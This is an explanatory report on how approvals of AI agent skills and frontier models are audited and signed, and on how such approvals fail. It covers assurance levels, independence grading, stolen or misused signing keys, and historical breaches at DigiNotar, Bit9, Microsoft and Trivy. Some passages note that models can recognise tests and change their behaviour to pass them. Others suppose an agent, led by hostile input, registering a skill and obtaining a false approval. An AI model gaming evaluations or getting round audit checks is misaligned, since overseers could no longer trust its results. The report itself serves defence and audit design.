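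Those percentages are estimates from a classifier. Unit 42 describes the flagged skills as candidates for review, since nobody ran them to confirm an attack, and it concedes that an adversary who had studied the method could defeat it. Results also differ widely between studies. By this count, more than a fifth of the registry showed signs of hostile intent, while ClawHub's own process, a few months later, called 0.3% of skills malicious and 37.8% suspicious. The surveys used different snapshots and definitions, so neither figure refutes the other. But a statement such as "this auditor rejects malicious skills" means little until the auditor defines "malicious".

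### Assurance levels for frontier models

People usually spend days, weeks or months testing a frontier model, one within about a year of the state of the art, before giving a verdict on it. But readers cannot tell from a favourable conclusion how thorough the audit was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit. A level describes how well the evidence supports the conclusion, not how safe the system is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

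| Level and duration | Evidence the auditor needs | What the audit can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | Remote access to several versions of the model, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents; the company's written statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in stated policy | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out; any intentional concealment |
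| AAL-2, moderate: months | Partial access to the system's internals; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; safety documents; staff interviews | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high: several years | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
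| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the hardware; several independent audit teams; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

When the proposal appeared in January 2026, existing audits reached AAL-1 at most. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. They estimated, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 a million dollars or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 several million a year.

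At AAL-1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, and a careful conclusion is worded to reflect this. One of the paper's example conclusions is that the auditor found no evidence, during three weeks of testing through an API, that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. This wording limits the claim to a particular test duration, type of access, kind of attack and level of reliability. An attestation that said only "safe" would omit those limits, and the wholesaler's software could not recover them.

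### Why test results travel badly

Even a thorough test directly shows only how a model behaved during that test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, says it is very difficult to make results informative outside the test's specific setting.

The test behind an approval may not measure what its name suggests. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It separates two questions that a single score can hide: whether a test measures the ability it claims to measure (construct validity) and whether the result holds in real conditions (external validity). A model could do well on exam questions about laboratory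 safety and still give a technician bad advice in a long, confused conversation. If testers use prompts that suit a model badly, they can also underestimate what it can do and so make it look safer than it is.

Another reason is that a product can differ from the model that was tested. The deployed system may have different safety filters, or tools that the test never included. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from a model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, adds sources of variation to the result. Models can also recognise a test and change their behaviour to pass it. More tests of the same kind would not solve this, because the model could recognise those too.

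Evaluators can also be short of time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra before its public release, but received four. According to NPR, SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, which says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

The evaluators still see some value in testing. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, counts the results among the industry's best evidence on safety. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current AIs do not game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. These views are compatible with the doubts above, because a result can be good evidence on a particular question but poor support for a general verdict of "safe".

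### Grading the auditor's independence

Two audits that use the same tests can deserve different amounts of trust, because the audited party may control one of the auditors or supply it with altered records. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, a protocol from September 2026 for audits of AI agents, replaces the usual yes-or-no judgement of independence with three grades, each from 0 to 3.

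| | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal: who controls the auditor | The agent or its operators review themselves | A second team in the same organisation | An outside firm that the audited party pays | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access |
| Substrate: what technology the two share | The same model family, tools and hosting | A different model version, with shared tools, safety filters or hosting | A different model family, vendor and tools | No shared component that learns from data, and a separate path to the records |
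| Evidence: who could have altered the records | The agent, which gives its own account | The provider, which keeps the logs | The provider, but only before it commits the records to a signed log with outside witnesses | Nobody short of an attacker who breaks the secure hardware or its root of trust |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. The argument is that a weakness in any one area is enough to get an undeserved approval. An auditor under the company's control can sign any opinion, an auditor built on the same model as the system it examines tends to miss what that model misses, and altered records can be made to support any conclusion. In the paper's example, a regulator appoints the auditor, which earns a 3 for control. But the auditor uses the same model as the system and relies on logs that the system wrote about itself, so it gets 0 on the other two and 0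 overall.

The paper also grades two audits of an agent that matches purchase orders, invoices and goods receipts, a case close to the wholesaler's. In the first, a company's own audit team checks the agent with a second agent from the same model family, using the provider's logs. The grades are 1, 0 and 1, so the audit scores 0, the lowest of the three, even though a real team ran a second check. In the second, an outside firm uses another vendor's model, a fixed set of matching rules and hardware-attested records. The grades are 2, 3 and 3, so that audit scores 2.

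Taking the minimum of the three grades is a sensible precaution, but a single number discards information, and a 2 for control may not be worth as much as a 2 for evidence. In the paper's mathematical model, for the worst type of fault, an in-house team with grades of 1, 3 and 3 would catch and report 51.6% of the faults that the agent had missed. An audit with a 2 on every count would catch and report 45.8%, although its overall grade is higher. The model's inputs are assumed rather than measured, so these percentages do not describe any real audit, but they do support the paper's rule that an auditor should publish all three grades. The two grades other than control would be new to most readers of audit reports, since professional codes concentrate on who controls the auditor.

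The paper concedes that even a perfect score does not account for a compromise of the root behind the hardware's attestations. The grades also don't measure the quality of the auditor's questions, so a badly designed audit with high grades produces what the paper calls "well-attested irrelevance".

### What the attestation should state

A record can be authentic and still cover less than a reader assumes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* cites a company that kept digests of pages at 3,413 public web addresses. The company excluded 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of the page, and in 74 of those cases the software had stopped reading at exactly its size limit. A digest of half a page is still a correct digest of that half, and anyone can sign it. Similarly, a reviewer who ran out of time halfway through the invoice skill could still sign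 a correct digest of the whole folder.

Under the protocol, every important record should therefore state whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from, and what the auditor left out and why. For model evaluations, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly wants evaluators to define precisely what they measured and acknowledge what they excluded. Brundage and colleagues add the level of assurance, the reasoning behind each conclusion, and the conditions under which it remains valid, such as a particular model version and safety configuration. If one of those conditions changes, the approval should lapse or drop to a lower level until someone reviews it.

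None of these proposals was written for skills, but they carry over easily. An attestation for the invoice skill might contain the following.

| Field | Example | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Searched all instructions and scripts for hidden commands; did not test accuracy on real invoices | That "safe" means the skill reads invoices correctly |
| Method | One automated scan and one human reviewer; read every file to the end but ran none of them | That somebody watched the skill at work |
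| Version | The skill's SHA-256 digest; the scanner's release number and the language model behind it | That the verdict covers a later skill, or comes from a scanner with the same name and another model |
| Date | Examined on 5 October 2026; lapses after 90 days | That the auditor knew about attacks discovered since |
| Known limits | On a labelled test set, the scanner missed 7% of malicious skills and blocked 6% of harmless ones; the verdict excludes anything the skill downloads and any other skill installed beside it | That a pass rules out harm |

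The last field should give both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, because a scanner can avoid missing anything by flagging everything. The rates should come from a test on skills of the same kind, or the attestation should state that they don't. The date matters even when the skill stays the same, because scanners' verdicts shift over time, as *After the Party* notes.

The wholesaler's software can enforce some of these fields. It can check the digest and the expiry date. If auditors use an agreed set of terms for scope and method, it can check those too, so a policy can require "instructions read in full". Free text about known limits has no effect on the software, but it helps the person who decides whether to put the auditor on the trust list. That person needs to read it before the first skill arrives.

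## What can someone do with a stolen auditor key?

Someone who steals the security firm's signing key can forge every field of an attestation, including the description of a careful audit. There are other ways to get a false approval, and those are harder to fix by revoking the key.

### Five routes to a false approval

Suppose an attacker wants a false approval for a skill that redirects the wholesaler's payments.

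A thief could copy the auditor's key, and he wouldn't always have to break in, because owners sometimes expose their keys by accident. *A Longitudinal Study of Android Apps Signing Key Protection* (2026) is about developers who left files containing their signing keys in public code repositories. Anyone who recovered such a key could sign a forged app as the developer. A thief with a copy of the auditor's key can sign attestations on his own machine at any time, and the auditor's systems will have no record of them.

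An attacker could also misuse the auditor's signing service without copying the key. A careful firm may keep its key in a device that signs on request and never releases the key, but an attacker can still get signatures if the device accepts his requests. *Context-Aware Trust Verification for Identity-Based Software Signing* (Okafor, Davis and Torres-Arias, 2024) describes three ways to gain this access: taking over the signer's account, compromising the identity provider (the service that confirms who has logged in), or tampering with the signing program so that it signs more than the signer intended. *Speranza* (2023), a design for signing software without revealing the signer's identity, treats a compromised login as equivalent to a stolen secret key. Copying the key and misusing the service both count as *key compromise*, which is any event that lets an unauthorised party produce valid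 signatures.

A related attack corrupts the record before the service signs it. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* gives the example of a build platform that creates its provenance on the build machine, so an adversary who controls that machine can get the platform to sign a false record. An auditor would have the same weakness if it opened suspicious skills on the machine that writes its verdicts.

An attacker could instead deceive the auditor by hiding the harmful part of the skill well. This may often be the easiest option, since malicious skills got past all six scanners that Yang and colleagues tested. The attacker could also bribe or threaten the auditor into knowingly signing a false verdict.

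The attacker could instead add his own key to the wholesaler's trust list. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) distinguishes a compromised issuer, which can sign a false statement, from a compromised root, which can make unauthorised issuers appear valid. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, the agent's software locks its list of signers before it reads any outside input, and every later attempt to add a key fails. This prevents a malicious skill from adding a key while the agent runs, but someone with an administrator's password could still add one before the agent starts.

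| Route | Does revoking the auditor's key repair it? | What else the repair takes |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the key | Yes, for new forgeries, once relying parties learn of the revocation | Separating earlier genuine approvals from forged ones |
| Misuse the signing service | Only if the auditor has shut the attacker out; otherwise he can sign with the replacement key | Securing the account or program and withdrawing the false approvals |
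| Deceive the auditor | No; nobody else has the key, and revoking it would cancel good approvals too | Withdrawing the mistaken approval and improving the audit |
| Bribe or coerce the auditor | No; the same person can sign with a new key | Removing that person, or taking the auditor off the trust list |
| Add a false key to the trust list | No; the forgeries don't use the auditor's key | Deleting the false key and securing the list |

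When a harmful skill is found with an approval in the firm's name, the firm may not know at first which route the attacker took, but good records can narrow it down. If the signature doesn't verify under any of the firm's real public keys, the fault is in somebody's trust list. If it does verify but the signing service has no record of making it, someone probably copied the key. If the service has a record but there is no matching audit, that suggests someone misused the service. If there is a matching audit, that suggests the auditor was deceived or dishonest. An attacker who can alter these records can mislead the firm about which route they took.

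*Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a bulletin from the American standards agency NIST, lists much the same threats to ordinary software signing, including key theft, misplaced trust in keys and the signing of malicious code. It has no separate entry for a corrupt signer. A list of threats to auditor attestations needs one, because some of the people who pay for an auditor's judgement have a stake in the result.

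### Why the key is worth more than any one skill

An attacker with a stolen auditor key can approve any digest for everyone who lists that auditor. An attacker who only deceives the auditor gets one false approval, and must deceive the auditor again for the next skill. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) observes, in discussing software registries, that central control points attract attacks, and an auditor's key is also a central control point.

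A false approval can also remove a human check. In the scheme from *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, an "unverified" skill needs separate permission for every action that the software cannot undo, such as a payment. Once an authorised signer has attested that the skill stays within its declared capabilities, the software approves the declared actions automatically. Someone who stole that signer's key could declare payments in a skill's manifest, sign it, and have the agent pay without prompting anyone. The paper excludes theft of the operator's signing key from its threat model.

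A forged approval passes the same checks as a genuine one, so nothing in the wholesaler's records would look wrong, and a monitor that looks for failed checks would miss the forgery. MITRE ATT&CK's *Subvert Trust Controls* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, notes that stolen code-signing certificates likewise yield a valid signature. It adds that preventive controls cannot easily stop this technique because it abuses features of the system itself.

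### What the thief still cannot do

If the thief changes the invoice skill, he has to sign a new statement with the key, because any change gives the folder a new digest that the existing approval doesn't cover. That statement is evidence against him if the firm ever sees it, because it contains the digest of a folder the firm never examined.

The thief also has to deliver the folder. The signing key gives him no control over the registry or the publisher's account, so he must either publish a skill of his own and hope that agents choose it, or compromise something else as well. This is a substantial obstacle if he wants to reach one particular company, but a smaller one if he doesn't mind whom he reaches.

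Any limits that the trust list places on a signer also apply to a thief using that signer's key. Rodriguez (2026), in *Agent Identity URI Scheme*, builds such a limit into the addresses of AI agents, which include the organisation vouching for them. A key stolen from one organisation could then support false claims only about that organisation's agents.

A policy that requires further evidence also limits the thief. If the wholesaler requires approvals from two auditors, one stolen key is not enough. Okafor and colleagues propose DiVerify, a system that accepts a signature only with fresh identity claims from several independent providers and a report that nobody has modified the signing program. The report must come from a component outside that program's control. A copied key alone would fail this test. DiVerify still assumes that the attacker has not compromised all the providers at once.

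A signing key does not decrypt anything, but the SIGIL auditors described by Shen and colleagues also use a private key to decrypt the skills they review. A thief who obtained decryption access could read developers' unreleased work, and revoking that access later would not undo the disclosure.

### Backdated approvals and false revocations

The thief chooses the dates in the statements he signs. He can set a distant expiry date, so the acceptance rule's expiry check gives little protection unless the wholesaler sets its own maximum age for statements. He can also enter a signing date from before the theft.

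Backdating becomes useful to the thief once the auditor has discovered the theft. The auditor would want to revoke the key only from the day of the theft, so that earlier, genuine approvals stay valid. But a forgery dated a month before the theft would then also be accepted, because its signature is mathematically as valid as the genuine ones. Anyone checking an approval therefore needs independent proof of when the signature existed, since the signer's own date can be false.

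A thief can also use the firm's key to block good content. If the key can sign withdrawals as well as approvals, the thief can withdraw the approval of the real invoice skill, and the wholesaler's agent will stop reading invoices. A forged "unsafe" verdict would have the same effect if the wholesaler refuses anything a listed auditor has rejected. OWASP recommends allowing revocation of a single version, a key and everything signed under it, or an entire publisher. Under that arrangement, someone who gained the authority to revoke publishers could disable all of a competitor's skills at once.

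*KYA* (2026), a design for supervising autonomous systems, accepts the risk of an outage in exchange for protection against false permissions. Someone who steals the key that signs its recommendations can impose needless restrictions but cannot loosen a limit below the platform's default. This trade-off is sensible for a system that only issues restrictions, but an auditor can make it only partly, because its approvals exist to permit things.

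A thief who only wants to cause an outage can publish the key without forging anything. The auditor must then revoke it, and every approval that depends on it becomes doubtful.

### How many loads a theft exposes

The damage from forged approvals depends on how many agents load the content before the revocation reaches them. A simple model multiplies a rate by a time:

> exposed loads = loads per hour × (hours to detect + hours to decide + hours to spread)

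Loads per hour counts only the content that relying parties load because of a forged approval. Detection starts when that content first becomes available, which may be long after the theft, and ends when the auditor has evidence of a problem. The decision then lasts until the auditor issues the revocation. Spread is the time from then until the last relying party's software acts on the revocation.

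In an invented example, agents load falsely approved skills 2,000 times an hour. The auditor takes 72 hours to notice the theft and 4 hours to decide on a revocation, which then takes 24 hours to reach everyone. By then, agents have loaded falsely approved skills 2,000 × (72 + 4 + 24) = 200,000 times.

This slightly overstates the total, because some relying parties update before the final hour. If they update evenly over the 24 hours, about half of the loads in that period are safe and the total falls to 176,000. There would also be fewer victims than loads, because one agent may load the same skill fifty times and some loads will do no harm.

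The invented detection time may be too short. According to Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026), an attacker compromised two machines at the certificate company DigiCert, which took almost two weeks to notice one of the compromises but revoked the certificates within 24 hours of discovery. If detection took two full weeks, the invented total would rise to 728,000.

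Each kind of defence reduces a different part of the product. The figures below change one assumption at a time in the invented example.

| Defence | What it reduces | Changed assumption | Exposed loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public log of approvals that the auditor checks against its own records | Hours to detect | 72 hours become 6 | 68,000 |
| An agreed rule for when to revoke, and a named person with authority to do it | Hours to decide | 4 hours become 1 | 194,000 |
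| More frequent revocation checks by relying parties | Hours to spread | 24 hours become 1 | 154,000 |
| A second auditor's signature, required by half of the affected agents | Loads per hour | 2,000 loads become 1,000 | 100,000 |

Faster detection could save the most time in this example because detection takes the longest. RFC Editor's *SCITT Architecture* (2026), an internet specification for publishing signed statements about artefacts, compares registration in a public log to notarisation. The log's operator confirms that a statement meets a policy before recording it. Registering a forged verdict lets the auditor find it, though it doesn't make the verdict true. This works only if relying parties refuse approvals that are missing from the log and someone at the auditing firm reads the log.

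The decision can take longer than four hours when the evidence is ambiguous. The Android study separates potential leakage, where a key has been exposed, from confirmed compromise, where someone can recover the key and use it. An auditor that finds its key file in a public repository may be unable to tell whether anyone took it. Revoking the key immediately disrupts every customer, but waiting for proof gives a possible thief more time. *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025) models any key stored on a compromised machine as compromised, along with everything signed with it. This strict rule would make the decision quick, but it would also invalidate many harmless approvals.

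OWASP recommends that software check revocation status whenever it loads a skill, and reuse a saved answer only for a limited time. That time limit is the longest delay before software that can reach the revocation service learns of a revocation. In Rodriguez's design, software saves public keys and fetches new ones when a verification fails. A forgery made with a stolen key passes verification, so it would not trigger an update, and software would still need to check for revocations.

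### Who would want the key

Criminals are the obvious candidates to steal an auditor's key, since they already steal the means to sign software. The Hacker News' *GoldenEyeDog Subgroup Linked to DigiCert Breach and Code-Signing Certificate Theft* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Expel attribute the DigiCert theft to part of a Chinese cybercrime group, which used the certificates to sign its own malware. But another group, FIN7, signed malware with certificates it had bought legally, according to MITRE ATT&CK. Similarly, an attacker skilled enough to pass an ordinary paid audit has little need for the auditor's key, so better audits would make the key more attractive.

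States have used the same methods. The catalogue includes Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. It carried a driver signed with a compromised certificate from the chip maker Realtek. A state may use a stolen key only once, to gain access to one ministry or laboratory. The exposure model doesn't capture that danger well, because a single load could be the whole purpose of the attack, and a key used once is hard to catch. States can also put pressure on auditors within their reach, so coercion is a more realistic option for them than for most criminals.

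A developer has a simpler motive, because a favourable verdict lets it sell its product. It would probably try to persuade or pay the auditor before trying to steal the key. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026), which proposes ways for AI agents to check one another's claimed abilities, concedes that collusion between a provider and its attester is still profitable in the short run, until customers have seen enough poor results to notice. The paper's main remedy is to have the attester publish a test that others can repeat. This helps less when the test is expensive, or when the attester has chosen questions that favour the provider.

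Shen and colleagues try to make bribery unprofitable with fines. An auditor in SIGIL who votes against the consensus loses a deposit worth twice the base reward for an audit. Their analysis assumes that a rational briber would offer less than this fine, so the auditor does better by voting honestly. That assumption looks weak by itself, because a skill that could redirect payments at thousands of companies might easily be worth more to its maker than two audit fees. The stronger protection in the model is that the other 19 auditors vote honestly, so buying one vote gains a briber nothing. A wholesaler that relies on a single auditor has no such protection. The fine also doesn't deter a thief, because the deposit at risk belongs to the auditor whose key he stole.

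The threat from an AI system under evaluation is much more speculative. A system that sought its own deployment would have reason to want a favourable verdict, but there seems to be no public report of one trying to obtain an auditor's key. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* offers the closest support. It lists the agent itself as one of three adversaries, because a model error or hostile input could lead the agent to write, register and use a new skill. The paper doesn't regard this agent as malicious in the usual sense, and the agent steals nothing. It could still get a false approval by accident if its machine can send requests to a signing service, which is a good reason to keep such services out of an agent's reach.

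## What happened when trusted approvers were compromised?

There appear to be no public reports of an AI auditor's signing key being stolen. This is only weak evidence that such keys are well guarded, because few of the firms that judge skills sign their verdicts.

The known cases of failed approvers come from older kinds of approval. Four of them illustrate different routes to a false approval: an intruder at the certificate company DigiNotar misused a signing service, the security firm Bit9 lost control of a key, dishonest developers deceived Microsoft, and attackers took over a checking tool called Trivy.

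### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar, a Dutch company that began in 1998 as a venture of notaries, issued certificates for websites. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular web address. A browser accepts it if the signer is on the browser's trust list, and most browsers and operating systems listed DigiNotar. The company vouched only for a site's identity, such as whether it belonged to Google, and not for the safety of its content. DigiNotar also issued certificates for Dutch government services and for electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones.

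The security firm Fox-IT investigated the break-in, and its final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), found that an intruder had controlled all eight servers that managed certificates. The signing keys were in a separate hardware module, and staff activated them with smartcards. But some were always active, because DigiNotar used them to sign lists of revoked certificates automatically. Anyone who controlled the servers could also use those keys to sign other things.

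The intruder therefore did not need to copy the keys. Hoogstraaten and colleagues describe misuse of the keys inside the module but report no copying. They could not check the module's own logs, because the module deleted them whenever it was switched off, and someone had switched it off before they arrived.

The investigators identified 531 forged certificates. Of these, 344 were for web addresses, including those of Google, Skype, Facebook, the CIA and Britain's Secret Intelligence Service. The other 187 imitated the names of certificate authorities, the companies that issue certificates. The true total is unknown. The investigators recognised the forgeries by their odd names, so they could have missed one with an ordinary name, and the intruder had deleted records from the servers where the logs were kept. They also found 236 serial numbers they could not match to any certificate, although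 many may belong to forgeries they had already counted.

The intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first forged certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed nine days later, when it restored a broken routine test that compared the certificates issued with the company's own records. An auditor would make the same comparison between a public log of its approvals and its own files. The day after the discovery, the intruder issued another 124 certificates.

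DigiNotar revoked the forged certificates it knew about and believed by the end of July that it had contained the incident. It had missed a forged certificate for Google's sites, and that certificate's serial number survived only in a deleted database. On 28 August, 49 days after the intruder created the certificate, a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning that Google Chrome had shown him. Chrome showed the warning because the certificate failed an extra check that the browser made on certificates for Google's own sites.

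Almost all the victims were in Iran. From 4 August, an attacker used the Google certificate to pose as Google and intercept traffic meant for it, which probably exposed users' email and passwords. Anyone who could read a victim's email could also reset the passwords of the victim's other accounts.

The scale of the DigiNotar attack is known because many browsers check with the issuer that a certificate is still valid. DigiNotar's status service returned "good" 654,313 times for the forged Google certificate, to 298,140 different internet addresses, and 95% of the requests came from Iran. Most of the other addresses that investigators sampled belonged to relay services, which people in Iran could have been using. The number of addresses is only a rough estimate of the number of people, since several people can share an address and one person can use several.

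These figures give a real case to compare with the earlier estimate of exposure, which multiplied loads per hour by the hours until revocation took effect. Browsers checked the certificate about 1,060 times an hour on average between 4 August and its revocation on 29 August, so each extra day added roughly 25,000 checks. But the estimate assumed that an approver who discovers a problem revokes all the forgeries. DigiNotar discovered the break-in before the attack on Google's users began, but it failed to find one forgery, which caused most of the harm.

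Revoking individual certificates also failed to stop forgeries that were missing from DigiNotar's records. These passed the status check because the service followed the standard of the time, which treated an unfamiliar serial number as acceptable. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the service to answer "revoked" for every serial number it did not recognise. An auditor that publishes only a list of known forgeries would have the same weakness.

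By then, browser makers had stopped relying on DigiNotar's own efforts. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) announced the company's complete removal from the trust list in Mozilla's software, including Firefox. Mozilla complained that DigiNotar had revoked some forged certificates six weeks earlier without telling it, though several were for Mozilla's own add-ons site. *Operation Black Tulip*, a note from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also lists the failure to report the attack first among its concerns. Microsoft removed DigiNotar from the Windows trust list as well, according to US-CERT's *Fraudulent DigiNotar SSL Certificate* (2011).

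Taking DigiNotar off the list was not enough, because browsers could still accept its certificates if another certificate authority had vouched for it (Mozilla, 2011). Mozilla therefore added an explicit rule to reject DigiNotar's certificates. The wholesaler that uses the invoice skill could have the same problem if it deleted an auditor's key from its trust list while another trusted key still vouched for that auditor. It would also need to add the auditor to its revoked set.

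The parties also disagreed at first about how much to revoke. The Dutch government asked Mozilla to exempt the certificates for government services, because its security team judged that DigiNotar issued them through a separate process that the intruder had not reached. Mozilla agreed. The government then audited DigiNotar and withdrew its assurance, according to a Mozilla statement copied to Launchpad, a site for software developers. The server that issued government certificates was one of the eight that the intruder had controlled.

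Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected authorities, even one dated before the break-in, because the intruder might have made lookalikes with the same serial numbers and dates. The only exception was an authority for card payments, whose smartcard had reportedly been in a vault throughout. The revocation therefore also affected lawyers, notaries and ministries with genuine certificates.

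The Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the Gmail user's post. VASCO (2011), which owned DigiNotar, expected to lose $3.3 million to $4.8 million, before any claims for damages. DigiNotar's government certificates were not withdrawn until 28 September, and most of the rest not until 1 November, while the tax administration kept using its DigiNotar certificates with extra precautions.

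### Bit9, 2012–2013

Bit9, an American security company, sold a product that let a computer run only approved software, and it helped companies list the software their staff could use. Antivirus programs, by contrast, look for files known to be bad and allow everything else. Bit9 had about 1,000 customers, including US government agencies and large defence, energy and financial companies, according to Firstpost, a news site.

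Bit9's product also accepted Bit9 as a publisher by default. KrebsOnSecurity (2013), a news site on computer crime, explained that a machine with the approved-list policy would run anything Bit9 had signed. Customers' computers treated evidence of who had made a file as permission to run it.

The attackers gained access to one of Bit9's certificates for signing software and its secret key. KrebsOnSecurity's *Malware Found Matches Code Used Vs. Defense Contractors in 2012* (2013) reported that Bit9 had not actively signed files with the certificate since January 2012, but had not revoked it, and it was not due to expire until May 2013. In July 2012 an employee started a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that still held the certificate. Bit9 also admitted that it had failed to install its own product on a handful of its computers.

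It is unclear whether the attackers copied the key. Press reports called the certificate stolen, while Bit9's chief executive, Patrick Morley, wrote of "temporary access". The virtual machine was off from August to December, so signatures from those months would suggest that the attackers had a copy. The two signed files that KrebsOnSecurity traced both date from July, when the machine was on, but the other files could have been signed at any time.

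The earlier of the two files dates from 13 July 2012. Bit9 learned of the breach 200 days later, on 29 January 2013, when an outside party that was not a customer alerted it.

Bit9 gave antivirus companies the digests of 33 files that the attackers had signed. It said the attackers had sent malware to three customers, which it described only as "three non-critical infrastructure entities". According to KrebsOnSecurity, attackers had used the same malware against American defence contractors in 2012. How much damage the three customers suffered is unclear. CRN's *Bit9 Admits Systems Breach, Stolen Code-Signing Certificates* noted that Morley did not say how the incident had affected them or whether they had lost data.

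The attackers could have used the key to approve malware at about 1,000 organisations, but Bit9 knew of only three that had received any. Its technology chief, Harry Sverdlove, said the attackers targeted Bit9 because they could not reach its customers directly. That explanation is flattering to a company that sells protection, and Bit9 offered no evidence of failed attacks on those customers. But Jeremiah Grossman of WhiteHat Security, another security firm, independently gave a similar explanation, and the small number of known victims is consistent with it.

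Silicon UK's *Bit9 To Share Data On Certificate Hack* reports that Bit9's product missed the signed malware and that other security tools caught it later. A customer that relied only on Bit9's approval would have had no other tool to catch it.

Bit9 revoked the certificate, obtained a new one and prepared an update to stop its product from running malware signed with the old one. The update suggests that revocation alone would not have stopped the signed files on customers' machines. Bit9 could change the software that enforced its approvals, but the auditor of the invoice skill has no such control over the wholesaler's software.

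The theft of Bit9's key is the closest precedent for a stolen auditor key, because customers relied on Bit9 to decide what was safe. The match isn't exact, since Bit9 used the key to identify its own files, whereas an auditor's key signs verdicts on other people's files. The difference hardly mattered on customers' computers, where a valid signature was enough to let a file run.

### Microsoft's driver-signing programme, 2022

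Microsoft certifies drivers, the programs through which Windows controls hardware. Drivers often run with more privileges than ordinary programs, so a malicious one can do great damage. Developers submit drivers to the Windows Hardware Developer Program, and Microsoft signs those that pass. Windows treats the signature as a reason to trust the driver, and the signature can help the driver get past ordinary security checks.

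In December 2022 a security advisory from Microsoft (2022) disclosed that attackers had been using drivers certified through this programme. Microsoft attributed the problem to several developer accounts and found no compromise of its own. The account holders had submitted malicious drivers, and Microsoft had signed them with its own key through its normal process. (The hacking group Storm-0558 did obtain a Microsoft key, but one for logins rather than drivers.)

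It is uncertain how long the drivers went unnoticed. Dark Reading's *Microsoft-Signed Malicious Drivers Usher In EDR-Killers, Ransomware* (2022) quotes Microsoft as saying that "a new attempt" on 29 September led it to suspend the accounts in early October. The wording implies earlier attempts. Microsoft published its advisory on 13 December, 75 days after the September submission.

According to Microsoft, the attackers had administrator rights on the machines before they used the drivers. Dark Reading describes the drivers as part of a toolkit for shutting down security software, and links them to ransomware. The false approval helped the attackers do more harm inside organisations they had already broken into.

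Microsoft suspended the accounts and added detections to block the drivers. It also revoked the certificates it had used to sign them, according to FortiGuard Labs' *Threat Actors Abused Signed Microsoft Drivers*. These measures dealt with the drivers Microsoft knew about, but could not stop other developers from deceiving it in the same way.

Seven months later, Microsoft (2023) issued a second advisory about more malicious drivers with its certification. It again blamed several developer accounts and reported no compromise of a Microsoft account. Windows Report's *Microsoft addresses malicious exploitation of certified Windows drivers* (2023) says that the security company Sophos had raised the problem in early February, about five months before that advisory. Reports from Trend Micro and Cisco followed, and the count reached 133 unsafe drivers, though Microsoft had not certified all of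 them.

An AI auditor will probably approve malicious content by mistake more often than it will have its key stolen, because many malicious skills already pass the scanners. After a mistaken approval, it should withdraw the verdict and look for other content from the same source.

### Trivy, March 2026

Trivy is an open-source scanner that looks for known security flaws in software. Many organisations run it automatically each time they build a program, and a clean result can allow the program to proceed. A clean scan therefore works as an approval, though it is not strictly an auditor attestation. The organisation runs the scanner on its own machines and acts on the result.

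Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, published the maintainers' account in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). In late February, attackers obtained an access token that gave them power over the project's release process. On 1 March, the Trivy team disclosed the incident and replaced its credentials, but some of the old ones still worked. According to the project's advisory in the GitHub Advisory Database (2026), the replacement took a few days, during which the attackers could have used a still-valid old token to read the new secrets.

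On 19 March the attackers used credentials that still worked to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also redirected nearly all the version labels of two add-ons that run Trivy in automated builds, so an organisation that requested a particular older version received the attackers' code under the same label.

The attackers compromised the checker rather than stealing an attestation key. There are no reports that they forged an auditor's signature or changed the result of a scan. Their code stole passwords and access keys from the machine while the genuine scan ran and produced its usual output. They also tried to steal more credentials from the project, including signing keys, but Aqua Security had not confirmed that they succeeded.

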